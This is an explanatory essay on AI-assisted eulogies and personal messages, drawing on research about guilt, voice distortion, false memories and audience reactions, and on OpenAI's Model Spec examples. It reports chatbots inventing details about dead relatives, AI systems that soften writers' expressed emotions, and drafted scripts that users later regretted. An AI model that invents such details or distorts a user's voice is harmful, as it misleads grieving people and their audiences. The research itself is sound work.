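Research on funerals comes closer to the daughter's situation but doesn't isolate the effect of writing the speech. In a 2020 review, Alexander Burrell and Lucy Selman found that five observational studies linked taking part in a funeral to better mental health or easier grief, and six did not. The interviews they reviewed suggested that funerals helped when relatives could shape them and say goodbye in a way that was meaningful to them. The daughter might do that by writing the speech, but also by choosing the music or asking her brother to speak.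 Even the favorable studies can't show that taking part helped, since people who are coping well are more able to take part.

A trial could answer the question more directly. Researchers could offer a few hundred mourners help with a eulogy, decide at random whether each gets a finished draft or a set of questions, and compare their grief six months later. The trial would have to measure more than symptoms, because a daughter might be glad for the rest of her life that she wrote the speech and still score the same on a grief questionnaire as someone who was given a draft.

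For now, an assistant has no good basis for telling her that writing the eulogy will help her heal, or that accepting a draft will hold her back. It can truthfully tell her that some people find it helpful to write about someone they have lost, and that she can do it whenever she likes.

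## What changes for the writer when an AI supplies the words

Even if a ready-made eulogy doesn't affect the daughter's grief, she might feel guilty reading it out, sound unlike herself, or end up believing something about her mother that a chatbot made up. Researchers have studied each of these possibilities, though seldom with mourners.

### Guilt about hidden help

*Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* (Givi, Kirk and Hass, 2026) describes five experiments with hundreds of participants. People imagined using AI to write an emotional message to someone they loved, such as an appreciation email, a birthday card or a love letter. In every scenario, they felt guiltier than when they imagined writing the message themselves.

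The researchers think the guilt comes from taking credit for someone else's words, and two of their comparisons support this. People felt no guilt about buying a card with a printed message, since everyone can see that the sender didn't write it. They felt just as guilty about having a friend secretly write the message as about using AI. The Prindle Institute also holds that a human ghostwriter raises much the same problem as a chatbot.

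The guilt was weaker when the message was for an acquaintance or when the sender never delivered it. Hass reports the same two limits in *Greed, Guilt, and Generative AI* (2026), a doctoral dissertation that includes the experiments. In TechRadar's *I write about AI for a living*, Hass also lists wedding vows among the messages that cause the strongest reactions.

The daughter will deliver the eulogy to people she is close to, so she might well feel guilty if she passes it off as her own. The example of the printed card suggests that telling her family she had help could ease the guilt. But people already know that the sender of a card didn't write its words, while she would have to bring up the chatbot herself, perhaps to relatives who dislike the idea. The researchers recommend using AI for ideas and adding personal details, but their account doesn't mention an experiment on whether this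 reduces guilt.

Guilt is also a poor guide to how much a person gains from doing the writing. People felt less guilty about messages they never delivered, so someone could let a chatbot write an unsent letter to a dead parent, feel fine about it, and miss the benefit of writing it themselves. The experiments are therefore a reason for the daughter to be open about having had help, but only a weak reason for her to write without it.

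They also measured how people feel when they imagine using AI, which may differ from how they feel after using it. The researchers' public account gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to tell whether the feeling is slight and brief or strong enough to trouble someone at a funeral.

### A friendlier voice than the writer's own

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 1,501 British adults' opinions on political proposals, on subjects such as immigration and health care. For each of three proposals, participants rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph for them, using the rating, the list or the paragraph. Participants could edit the result until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it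 only 23% of the time, and usually very little. In 63% of cases, they preferred it to their own paragraph.

About 10,000 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made the same writers seem more optimistic (by 9.6 points), more hopeful (9.1) and friendlier (4.5), but less angry (3.7) and less disgusted (3.5). They also made the writers seem more alike. This comparison included only AI paragraphs that the writers liked at least as much as their own, so the changes were in texts people were willing to use.

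The daughter's draft could change in the same way. She typed that her mother "got so mad if you thanked her," and a chatbot might turn this into a line about a woman who never sought recognition, which would be friendlier but less like her mother.

Giving the AI more text made a difference only when the text included participants' own sentences. Averaged over 20 of the rating scales, the paragraphs shifted readers' impressions by 10.5 points when the AI had only a number to work from and by 10.2 when it had a list of reasons. The shift fell to 6.0 when the AI improved the person's own paragraph and to 4.8 when it rewrote it. This suggests that a long questionnaire about the dead person may do little to keep a mourner's voice if the software then writes every sentence. The results also support building the eulogy from the daughter's own phrases, although even the rewritten paragraphs did not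 sound quite like their writers.

Most writers in this study said they disliked the idea of AI changing how their emotions came across, but then preferred paragraphs that did so. This is awkward for people who favor complying, because they follow Mill in treating a person's choice as evidence of what is good for that person. In a second experiment, 669 new writers had to acknowledge a warning about how AI tends to change people's writing, but they didn't edit more or like the AI text less. If the daughter says her draft is perfect, she is probably pleased with it, but it may still not sound like her.

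The preference is equally a problem for people who favor redirecting. These writers had already written their own paragraphs, so they weren't choosing the AI version to save effort. In 52% of the cases where they preferred it, they said it reflected their opinion better. If an assistant persuades the daughter to write the speech alone, she may like the result less and find it less faithful to what she thinks. She may be right about that, so her preference deserves weight. As in the experiment, an assistant could draft from a rough page of hers and show the two side by side so that she can compare them.

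Developers may have little reason to fix the problem. The researchers tried to stop the AI from making opinions seem more extreme, another change that writers disliked. Telling it to preserve the writer's position had no clear effect. Generating several paragraphs and picking the one closest to the writer's position cut the distortion by about half, but writers then preferred the AI text in only 49% of cases, down from 59%.

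People may edit a speech about their mother more carefully than a paragraph about immigration. The 2025 models in this study are also older than the ones people use now. A friendlier tone may do little harm to a eulogy, which is supposed to be fairly warm, but it could do more harm to a private letter from a daughter who is angry with her mother.

### Whose words they seem to be

In Baumler and colleagues' experiment, people felt that AI drafts they had edited sounded as much like them as texts they had written alone. Professional writers may be harder to satisfy. For *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (2024), Hwang, Liao and colleagues interviewed 19 of them while they wrote two passages of about 200 words with suggestions from GPT-4. For one passage, the model had a sample of the writer's work to imitate.

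The writers liked the personalized version, but they associated authenticity mainly with the process and experience of writing, which a good imitation doesn't provide. Imitation also made little difference to 30 keen readers, who rated the two kinds of passage about equally on preserving the author's voice. So if the daughter wants a speech that feels like hers, giving the assistant her old emails to copy may not be enough. Choosing the stories herself might do more. But the writers sell their work, and someone who writes one speech in ten years may not care as much.

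Feeling that a text is one's own is also different from remembering who wrote it. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people produce 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and a sentence about each idea, with a chatbot supplying half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, participants saw the sentences again and said where each idea and sentence had come from. The table gives the estimated chance that they were right.

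| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

People were worst at telling their own contributions from the chatbot's when the chatbot had supplied an idea and they had put it into words. They tended to think the idea was theirs, so they were right about its source less than half the time. People also overestimated their accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

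Collaborating with an assistant deliberately mixes its ideas with the writer's, so the writer may later forget whose were whose. Suppose the assistant suggests that a daughter end her speech by finally thanking her mother, and she writes that ending in her own words. A month later, she may sincerely believe that she thought of it. This may do her no harm if she finds the idea true, just as forgetting that it came from her aunt would do no harm. But her sense of having written the speech is weak evidence that she did most of the thinking. She could also give a false answer, in good faith, if her brother asks how much help she had.

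She would probably remember writing her mother's eulogy better than participants remembered their ideas about plastic waste. She can also reread the chat, which the participants couldn't.

### Messages people wished they hadn't sent

The best evidence of regret comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues used software to search 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might be distorting people's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They use *action distortion* to mean handing over a decision or an act that should express one's own values. It most often took the form of complete scripts, such as word-for-word messages to a partner, which people appeared to use unchanged.

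In about 50 cases, people had sent romantic interests, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them through, and many soon regretted it. Their comments included "it wasn't me" and that it felt "like playing someone else's game." Some of the messages made a conflict worse or led the recipient to block the sender.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported severe potential for action distortion in about one conversation in 6,000 and mild potential in roughly one in 50. Neither figure measures how often people regret an AI-written message. The researchers could see regret only when someone returned to the same conversation and expressed it. People who were happy with a message had less reason to return, and people who came to regret one months later would not appear in the data.

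Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, but less often than usual when they seemed to have acted on a distorted value judgment or script. Few users rate conversations, and those who do may not be typical. Still, the ratings are another sign that people's first reaction to a draft may not predict how they feel after using it.

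Many of the people in the cases that Sharma and colleagues describe were in the middle of a breakup or a family quarrel, and some asked for one message after another, with instructions on how many hours to wait between them. None of the cases is about a funeral. The daughter wants one speech and has until Thursday to reread it. An apology to a partner is much closer to Sharma's cases, because the sender may be upset and can send the draft within seconds. An assistant that writes one could ask whether it says what the person means, or suggest rereading it in an hour.

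Sharma and colleagues don't treat all AI drafting as harmful. In their example, someone who wants to protect a forest has an AI write a public comment about it. The comment is a problem if it misstates the person's position, regardless of who wrote the sentences. By this standard, a drafted eulogy is acceptable if it says what the daughter thinks of her mother. But signs of distortion were more common among vulnerable users, whose crises included bereavement, so it is worth checking with her that the eulogy says what she thinks.

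In its summary, Anthropic blames part of the problem on "Claude obliging rather than redirecting." Redirecting here mostly means helping people work out what they value. An assistant can do that by asking a question, without withholding a draft.

### When the AI writes and when it only asks

The trials of expressive writing had people write without AI. Researchers have begun to add AI to similar exercises, in roles ranging from asking questions to suggesting sentences. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026) compared these two roles in a trial with 401 people. Half wrote a letter of gratitude to a particular person, and half wrote a private reflection on what they were grateful for. Everyone wrote for at least 15 minutes.

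In one version, the AI suggested how to continue a sentence whenever the writer paused for about a second. After "Dear Baba, I just wanted to start off by saying," for example, it offered "thank you for always being there for me." In the other, it only asked questions, such as how a friendship had influenced the writer's experience of a hobby. A question appeared in a side panel when the writer requested one or stopped typing for 20 seconds.

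People in all four groups became more satisfied with their lives and more grateful. Those who got suggested text had slightly larger gains in positive feelings. Their balance of positive over negative feelings rose by 0.8 to 1.6 points on a scale from -24 to 24, while it didn't rise among people who got only questions. This goes against the idea that writing loses its emotional benefit if an AI supplies some of the words.

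The people who got questions gave themselves more credit for the finished text than those who got suggestions. Among those who got suggestions, people who accepted more of them liked the system better but felt less in control and less as though the text was theirs. Accepting suggestions may have weakened their sense of ownership, or people who cared less about the task may have accepted more. There was no clear difference between the two versions in how much people revealed about themselves, as scored by another AI model.

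No group wrote without AI, so the trial can't show whether either kind of help was better than none. Spending fifteen minutes thinking about a favorite person might have cheered people up even without AI. The versions also differed in layout as well as in who supplied the words. The suggestions appeared in the text, while the questions appeared in a side panel, where some people overlooked them. A gratitude letter is more like a eulogy than most writing exercises are, but the researchers did not recruit people who had just lost someone, and the AI never gave anyone a finished letter.

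*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that talking with a chatbot made people happier. Some participants discussed emotional topics with a chatbot, which asked questions such as what had made them feel that way, while others wrote journal entries alone on the same topics. The journal writers spent only about a minute on each topic, far less than in expressive writing, and the study measured how happy people felt at that moment. Talking to a chatbot could briefly lift someone's mood without helping them come to terms with a death.

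There is even less research on unsent letters. *The Words That Can't Be Shared* (2026), a study of how to design software for them, notes this gap and draws on journaling research instead. An assistant helping with a letter to a dead parent therefore has no direct evidence on whether to suggest sentences or only ask questions. Questions are the safer choice because they leave the writing to the person.

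### Invented memories

Eulogy and obituary generators sometimes invent details. A daughter writing about her mother will catch some of these ("she never played golf"), but a plausible one might become part of how she remembers her. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens with eulogies. The closest evidence comes from chatbots that imitate the dead.

For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked for at least a month to a chatbot that simulated someone who had died. Most had set one up in an ordinary chatbot app by describing the person. One woman showed her simulated grandmother an old photo. The chatbot replied that it had been windy that day and that the woman, not wanting to wear her scarf, had wrapped it around her grandmother's neck. Afterwards, the woman could not tell whether she had forgotten this or the chatbot had made it up.

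Other people's memories changed in ways they welcomed. One said talking to a simulated grandmother had made vague memories stronger. Another was gradually forgetting how stern and stubborn her father had been, because she didn't want him to be like that. A flattering eulogy could encourage the same forgetting, though so could the polite things people say at any funeral.

The Oxford philosopher Helena Ward uses the term *mnemonic distortion* for the danger that false details generated by an AI become part of how someone remembers a dead person. Her paper appeared in *Philosophy & Technology* in November 2026, and SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) summarizes it. Ward accepts that memory is already unreliable and that a brother's stories can also change how someone remembers a parent. But a chatbot presents true and invented statements in the same voice, with nothing to tell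 them apart.

Ward compares this to reading a biography of an author one knows well. The reader recognizes many of the facts and so trusts the rest, including passages the biographer made up. Grief may also make people worse at checking, and users tend to overestimate how accurate language models are. A photograph is safer because it adds no new claims about the person.

If a drafted eulogy gets the scarves and the winter coat right, the daughter may not question a sentence about her mother knitting for the neighbors. There is experimental evidence that chatbots can change what people remember. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an American study in which a chatbot slipped small errors into conversations. People formed more false memories and remembered less of the correct information. However, the errors were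 deliberate, and the study did not test memories of a dead relative.

Some of the danger of chatbots that simulate the dead doesn't apply to a eulogy. The draft doesn't speak as the daughter's mother, so it lacks the authority of a familiar voice saying "I told you to wear your scarf." This difference may matter less than it seems. Pinter and Brubaker (2026) had 16 people try one AI that spoke as a dead person and another that spoke about the dead person, and the participants often chatted with the second as if it were the first. The daughter also reads one short text over two days, whereas Li and Lan's participants had talked to their chatbots for one month to two years. And a eulogy is a fixed text that she can show to someone else who knew her mother, while conversations with a simulation are usually private.

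An invented detail in a private chat may mislead one person, but in a eulogy it reaches everyone at the funeral, and in an obituary it may mislead grandchildren who never met the person who died. Ward thinks that mnemonic distortion depends on how developers design the software, and a eulogy assistant can avoid most of it by leaving a gap wherever it lacks a fact. To suggest a detail, it can put a question in the gap, such as "Did she make the scarves herself?"

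## How recipients and mourners judge words written with AI

The daughter will read the eulogy to people who knew her mother, and some of them may dislike that a chatbot helped. In most research on such reactions, people imagine someone who used AI for a personal message and then rate that person. The ratings are usually lower than for someone who wrote alone, as long as the raters know about the AI.

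### Vows, apologies and computer code

In *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025) compared how people judge those who use tools such as ChatGPT for different kinds of task. They ran six preregistered studies with 3,935 British participants. Some tasks were practical, such as writing computer code, a dinner recipe or a daily schedule. Others were *socio-relational*, meaning they express or maintain a relationship, such as writing a love letter, an apology note or wedding vows.

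People who used AI generally made a worse impression than those who did the work themselves, and their work was judged worse too. They drew much less criticism for using it on practical tasks than on social and relational ones. Those who used it for a personal message seemed lazier and less caring, authentic and trustworthy. A University of Kent summary of the research adds that this held even when they finished the task themselves, had good reasons for using AI and were honest about it. Collins's *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* reports that the researchers connect their results to a newlywed on Reddit who was deeply hurt to discover that her partner's vows came from ChatGPT.

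Effort explains part of the gap. Few people think worse of someone's character for saving time by getting a recipe from a chatbot. With a love letter, though, participants took the missing effort as a sign that the words weren't really the sender's and that the sender cared less about what the letter stood for.

In *Using AI for apologies could cause ‘Canadian Sorry’ to lose its soul*, Gonzales describes a "best-case" scenario in which a person used AI only for ideas and feedback, copied nothing word for word and was open about it. For love letters, vows and apologies, participants still rated this person as significantly less moral, warm and authentic than someone who hadn't used AI. This is the most awkward result for people who favor collaborating with AI. For code and recipes, the same kind of help didn't lower participants' ratings of the person's morality or warmth, although they thought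 the person had made less effort.

These participants judged the person less favorably even though they knew the person had kept the main role in the writing. Collaborating with AI is supposed to leave the daughter nearly everything that matters, but some of the value that the process of writing a personal text has for the relationship seems to disappear when the recipient learns that AI helped at all.

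Collaborating may still be the better way to use AI. The result compares it only with writing alone, so we don't know how much worse participants would have thought of someone who pasted in a finished draft. A statistically significant difference can also be small. The AI in this scenario contributed ideas, whereas an assistant that asks what her mother said about the winter coat gets its ideas from the daughter. Her family might appreciate that difference if she explained it, but "I used ChatGPT" doesn't convey it. The better arguments for collaborating are therefore that it gives her a truer speech and leaves more of the thinking to her. An assistant shouldn't promise that collaborating will also satisfy the audience.

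### How much help, and whose

Readers seem to care how much of the writing the AI did. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, had 261 people in Japan read texts of about 20 sentences and rate each author. They then told the readers that AI had written or edited a certain percentage of the text, from 0% to 100%, highlighted those sentences, and asked for new ratings. AI had actually written nearly all of every text, so the quality didn't change with the stated percentage.

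As the percentage rose, readers trusted authors less and found them less caring, competent and likable. Trust, caring and likability scores fell most for messages to other people: a thank-you letter, an email to a friend after a long silence, and a letter encouraging a friend in the hospital. On a seven-point scale, the caring score fell about half a point more for these messages than for descriptive texts such as an encyclopedia entry. The competence score fell less for the messages than for the descriptive texts, so readers seemed to doubt the letter writers' warmth more than their ability.

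Even a little help bothered some readers. One who learned that AI had done 10% of an apology letter questioned "whether it's truly sincere." But the most common type of comment, 183 out of 929, was that the AI's help seemed appropriate or hadn't changed the reader's impression, and two-thirds of these were about texts described as less than half AI's work. Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant. These results support keeping the assistant's share of a eulogy small, though highlighting random sentences is a crude way to imitate collaboration, since it can't represent help such as putting a daughter's stories in order.

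*Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance* (2023) describes an experiment in which 208 adults imagined a close friend, Taylor, sending them support, advice or birthday wishes. When Taylor had used AI, participants thought Taylor had made less effort, were less satisfied with the friendship and felt less certain about it. For example, they were less sure that Taylor liked them as a close friend, according to ScienceBlog's *AI can help write a message to a friend*. Help from another person may bother people just as much.

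Some participants instead learned that Taylor had help from a member of an online writing community, and they reacted about as badly. This fits the Prindle Institute's view that the problem is outsourcing of any kind. But only about 70 participants learned of each type of help, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference between human and AI help. The human helper was also a stranger, whereas the family might be pleased if the daughter's aunt wrote half the eulogy.

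The people in these experiments judged messages written for imaginary situations. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025), participants described emotional situations of their own, which is closer to real life. Across nine studies with 6,282 people, AI wrote the sympathetic replies, and the researchers labeled each as coming from a human or an AI. Participants found the replies labeled as human more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them.

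The difference came mainly from replies that emphasized shared feeling and care, which make up most of a condolence note. The wording alone can't explain it, because AI wrote both sets of replies. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* finds that people tend to rate AI's language as more empathic than human language, but rate a text as less empathic when they think it came from AI. A reply labeled as AI differs from a friend's note written with AI, because only the note comes from a person. But participants also found replies labeled as human less empathic and supportive when they suspected, without any hint from the researchers, that AI had helped, which is closer to the case of a friend's note.

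Senders may not expect these reactions, because AI help can feel different to them. Blockchain Research Lab's *New Research on the Societal Impact of Large Language Models* summarizes a 2026 study by its co-founder Lennart Ante, who interviewed 45 dating app users, 23 who had used AI for their own messages and 22 who had received such messages. Most of the senders said AI made them sound more like themselves. One described herself as "great in person but terrible at texting." Recipients said they felt "duped" or "violated," and some started putting slang or misspellings in their own messages to check whether a match would copy the slang or errors.

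Many senders also dreaded the first date, when they would have to be as witty as their messages. Interviews with 45 people can't show how common any of this is, and daters have reasons for suspicion that a family at a funeral lacks. But the gap between the message and the person is relevant to a eulogy, because the daughter reads hers aloud to people who already know how she talks.

### The Vanderbilt email

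The best-known real case is an institution's email about the shooting at Michigan State University, where a gunman killed three students on February 13, 2023. Three days later, the equity, diversity and inclusion office of Peabody College, part of Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, sent the email to its community. Signed by two deans and a graduate student, it called the killings a "tragic reminder of the importance of taking care of each other," according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023).

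Vanderbilt's Peabody EDI Office disclosed in its email about the Michigan State shooting that it had used ChatGPT. NBC Palm Springs' *Vanderbilt University apologizes for using ChatGPT to write mass shooting email* (2023) reports that the email ended with a line in smaller type, formatted like an academic citation: "Paraphrase from OpenAI’s ChatGPT AI language model, personal communication, February 15, 2023." The student newspaper, The Vanderbilt Hustler, covered the email in *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT* (2023). In a quotation reprinted by HuffPost, a senior whose sister attended Michigan State complained that officials couldn't "be bothered to reflect on it" themselves.

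The day after the email, associate dean Nicole Joseph apologized and called the use of ChatGPT "poor judgment." She and the other dean who had signed it then stepped back from their duties while the university investigated.

If the senders had left out the citation, most students might just have found the email bland. They were criticized for their honesty and didn't get much credit for it, and the word "paraphrase," which suggests that they had reworked the chatbot's text, didn't soften the criticism. But an office responsible for student welfare had less excuse than a grieving daughter, because its staff were doing their jobs and the message had little purpose except to show that they cared. *Using AI for Heartfelt Messages Triggers Self-Guilt* describes a similar pattern in the workplace, where people objected most to AI in messages that called for personal effort, such as a boss's sympathy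 after a tragedy, and much less in factual announcements.

### What people notice

Readers at Vanderbilt learned about the AI from a citation, but readers usually get no such notice. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) showed 647 American adults an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you message from a close friend or an application for a job as a nanny. AI had written all the emails, but the researchers gave readers different information about them. Readers then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and thoughtfulness. The table shows the average ratings on a standardized scale, where 0 is the average for all readers.

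| What readers knew about the email | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it alone | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it | -0.94 |

The gap between readers who believed Alex had written the email alone and those who believed AI had written all of it is very large, at 1.69 standard deviations. A randomly chosen reader from the first group would think better of Alex than one from the second about 88 times in 100. But readers who knew nothing about how the email was written were just as positive as those who believed Alex had written it alone.

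Even the readers who knew it could be either weren't very suspicious. If their impression was a weighted average of the two certain ones, the weights show how likely they thought it was that AI had written the email:

> Chance they gave to AI = (0.39 − 0.13) ÷ (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 0.2

The participants seem to have put the chance at about one in five, although 46% of them had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. They also thought their friends, relatives and close colleagues were less likely than Americans in general to do this.

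Seven months later, a second experiment with 654 people gave the same results with other messages, including texts apologizing for a canceled dinner. *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that two beliefs fully explained the penalty for AI: that the sender had made less mental effort, and that the text reflected the sender's feelings less accurately. Both experiments used messages written entirely by AI, so they can't show how readers would react to partial help. The first also dates from November 2024, and people may have become more suspicious since.

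People at a funeral may notice more than these readers did, because they know the speaker. In *Don’t let AI give your eulogy*, Blashki (2026) recalls a colleague's retirement where guests found a beautifully written speech lifeless and soon concluded that AI was involved. Blashki accepts that people are poor at spotting AI text in blind tests, but argues that listeners at a eulogy notice the absence of the particular person they came to hear. In One Foot Tsunami's *Don’t Let A.I. Write a Eulogy* (2026), the writer Dan Brooks describes a friend who became convinced during a eulogy that AI had written it. The friend felt he had heard "a computer save a man from thinking about his dead friend."

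Both audiences may have guessed wrong. Nervous people often write stiff speeches without any help, and a daughter who wrote the whole speech herself could face the same suspicion if she used stock phrases. Details like the scarf and the winter coat would protect her better than avoiding AI would, because a listener who remembers the coat is unlikely to wonder who arranged the sentences.

### Sympathy notes and funerals

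*The illusion of empathy* (Dorigoni and Giardino, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a test of condolence notes. Its 120 participants read a short printed note that a woman named Anna had received in the hospital, with flowers, from her friend Roberta. Anna either was terminally ill or had just had her first child. Participants rated the note, learned who had written it, and rated it again.

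When readers learned that Roberta had used ChatGPT, their average rating of the note's authenticity fell from 3.78 to 2.08 out of 5. It fell almost as much, from 3.80 to 2.15, when they learned that she had asked the florist to write it. When they learned that she had written it herself, it rose from 3.83 to 4.35. Ratings of how respectful the note was also fell for ChatGPT and the florist, but by less. Each version had only 40 readers, who were judging a note to somebody else, but the drops are too large to attribute to chance. The florist result again suggests that people mind when anyone or anything else writes the note in the friend's place.

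Nobody seems to have run an experiment like this with a eulogy, but mourners would probably be kinder than these raters were. A message from a stranger on a dating app is nearly all the recipient has to go on, so learning that AI wrote it removes most of the evidence about the sender. The daughter's family has known her for decades and may have seen her at the hospital every day, so a speech drafted with AI would hardly make them doubt that she loved her mother.

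A eulogy also differs from a condolence note in whom it is about. The widow reading a note wants a sign that her friend thought of her, and AI help weakens that sign. Listeners at a funeral mainly want to recognize the dead woman in the eulogy. This suggests that AI help would do more damage to a close friend's condolence note than to the daughter's speech, but it would take an experiment to find out. Experiments would also be needed to learn whether mourners excuse a person who had two days and no sleep, since good reasons didn't remove the penalty in the British studies.

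Mourners have reacted both well and badly to tributes written with AI. Tori McCun's eulogy for her father got a glowing response, but her sisters, who knew she had used ChatGPT, remained uneasy. Good's *Mourner can't believe best friend's family sobbed at funeral home's "handwritten" song* recounts a Reddit post by the best friend of a man who had died by suicide. The man's family wept at a tribute song they believed was handwritten and took comfort in it, while the friend was disgusted because it seemed obvious that AI had made it.

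Some people are touched to learn that someone used AI. In the interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), most participants saw a person's use of AI in a relationship as a sign of effort. One found out that her mother had asked a chatbot how to communicate with her, and said, "I almost wanted to cry right then." All the participants used AI for such advice themselves, which may have made them more sympathetic. The mother had also asked for advice, which is different from having a chatbot speak for her. Wang and Luppi likewise conclude that partners' reactions depend on whether the AI use seems to show care or to hand off a job, though they collected far more negative reactions than positive ones.

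Attitudes may also soften as people get used to writing with AI. Everyday Sociology Blog's *When Is Emotion “Real”?* (2026) points out that mass-produced cards may once have felt artificial too. The Japanese readers who knew more about AI were already more forgiving. But printed cards were never a secret, so attitudes toward AI may not soften in the same way while people hide that they used it.

### Whether to tell people

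A reader who wanted AI's help with a friend's eulogy asked Post, the etiquette writer, whether they would have to disclose it. According to the research, both choices carry risks. People may think less of a speaker who admits using AI, even if it did very little. If the speaker says nothing, listeners probably won't notice, but hiding it can leave the speaker feeling guilty, and recipients who find out for themselves can feel deceived.

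The user should decide whether to tell anyone that AI helped. A daughter writing her mother's eulogy knows whether her brother would mind, and she will have to live with his reaction. An assistant shouldn't add a note about AI to her speech or make her promise to tell anyone. If she asks, it can say that people often mind AI in personal messages, that there is little evidence about eulogies, and that it may help to describe what she did. "I told it stories about Mom and it helped me put them in order" gives her family more information than "I used AI."

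It is less obvious whether the assistant should mention how recipients might react when the user hasn't asked. Someone who thinks of AI as a better spellchecker may not know that a partner could take its use as a sign of not caring. One sentence is enough to warn them, and it leaves the choice with them. The evidence that recipients mind is strongest for apologies, love letters and vows, and it is reasonable to extend it to condolences for a close friend. After drafting an apology, for example, the assistant could write, "Some people mind if they learn that AI helped with an apology, so you may want to put this in your own words before you send it." It shouldn't repeat this when the user asks for a shorter version.

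The assistant can leave the warning out when it helps with the eulogy, because the evidence is thin and the warning would give her one more thing to worry about before Thursday. Asking her for something her mother used to say does more to prevent the problem. A death notice doesn't need a warning either. An organization that wants a message of sympathy after a tragedy should get one, because its readers will be looking for signs that someone there made an effort.

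Not mentioning AI is different from lying about it. A draft of wedding vows shouldn't include "I stayed up all night finding these words" unless the speaker did, for the same reason that a eulogy shouldn't mention a golf trophy the person never won. If Jamie texts Kia an apology written with AI and Kia asks whether Jamie wrote it, Jamie can decide how to answer, but the assistant shouldn't draft a reply claiming that Jamie wrote every word.

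## What the published rules for assistants say, and what assistants do

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how they want their assistants to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls OpenAI's Model Spec a formal framework for model behavior. The Spec consists mostly of instructions, many with sample replies that OpenAI labels as compliant or violations. Anthropic's constitution for Claude has fewer fixed rules and leaves more to the model's judgment.

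The examples below come from the October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI revises the document every few months. An update in December 2025 added principles for users under 18. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the main changes of August 18, 2026, as guidance on how the assistant should relate to teenagers, handle false premises, and describe its own abilities. OpenAI mentions no change to the examples, but both updates included small edits that it doesn't describe.

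### A card for a husband

OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants help writing a Valentine's Day card to their husband. In the preferred reply, the assistant asks whether the card should be romantic, funny or both, and whether the user would like to mention any special memories or qualities. In the reply OpenAI labels a violation, the assistant starts writing immediately, with "My Dearest [Husband's Name]" and a sentence about love as a guiding light. OpenAI comments that a completely generic card "would not really advance the conversation."

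By the same standard, a eulogy written instantly with a blank for the mother's name would also be a violation. But OpenAI objects only to the finished text. It doesn't suggest that the user would benefit from thinking about their husband, or that the husband might want a card in the user's own words. A user who supplied three good anecdotes would presumably get a finished card straight away.

The same part of the Model Spec also says the assistant "typically should take a stab" at a request and mention what else would help, unless a wrong guess would cause too much trouble or the task is too ambiguous or difficult with the information available. Where feasible, it should start work while asking its questions. OpenAI warns that trivial questions waste people's time.

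In another example that follows this default, a business wants a tweet announcing 40% off baked goods for Mother's Day, and the preferred reply offers three versions before asking whether to include anything about the brand. The difference is probably that the business has supplied the facts, while the user who wants a card has mentioned only a husband and a holiday.

The eulogy is more like the card, since the daughter has supplied no facts about her mother. But she is probably more tired than someone writing a Valentine, and a poor first draft does her little harm if she can throw it away. The short draft described earlier fits both of OpenAI's instructions, because it gives her something to start from and invites her to share a memory.

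She can also turn the questions off. OpenAI gives each instruction one of five levels of authority:

- *Root* instructions are fixed, and nobody can override them in a conversation.
- *System* instructions come from OpenAI, which can vary them between products or age groups.
- *Developer* instructions come from companies that build on OpenAI's models.
- *User* instructions come from the person typing, and some of OpenAI's own defaults have the same rank.
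- *Guidelines* are defaults that give way even to hints from the context.

The rule about asking for details is a guideline, so the assistant should stop asking when a user says "Just write it." It should probably also stop when a user only hints at this, as in "I've been up since four and I can't think." OpenAI's example of a hint is a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, which implies that some swearing is fine. OpenAI says it makes as many of its instructions as it can guidelines, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

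### A resignation letter

OpenAI comes closest to redirecting an adult in an example about quitting a job. A user who is quitting tomorrow asks for a professional resignation letter that makes clear they are tired of missing out on promotions. In earlier conversations, the user had said that saving for a home and having a stable income were priorities. In the preferred reply, the assistant brings up these priorities, says it wants to pause before drafting, and lists other options. OpenAI treats supplying the letter as a violation.

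The example illustrates a guideline called "Highlight possible misalignments," which is gentler than the example. OpenAI wants the assistant to just help in most situations. If the conversation seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, the assistant should say so briefly and respectfully, then accept the user's decision without trying to persuade them or repeatedly returning to the subject. The preferred reply makes the user ask for the resignation letter a second time. The assistant could have met the guideline by writing the letter and putting a one-line note above it, because the letter has no effect until the user hands it in.

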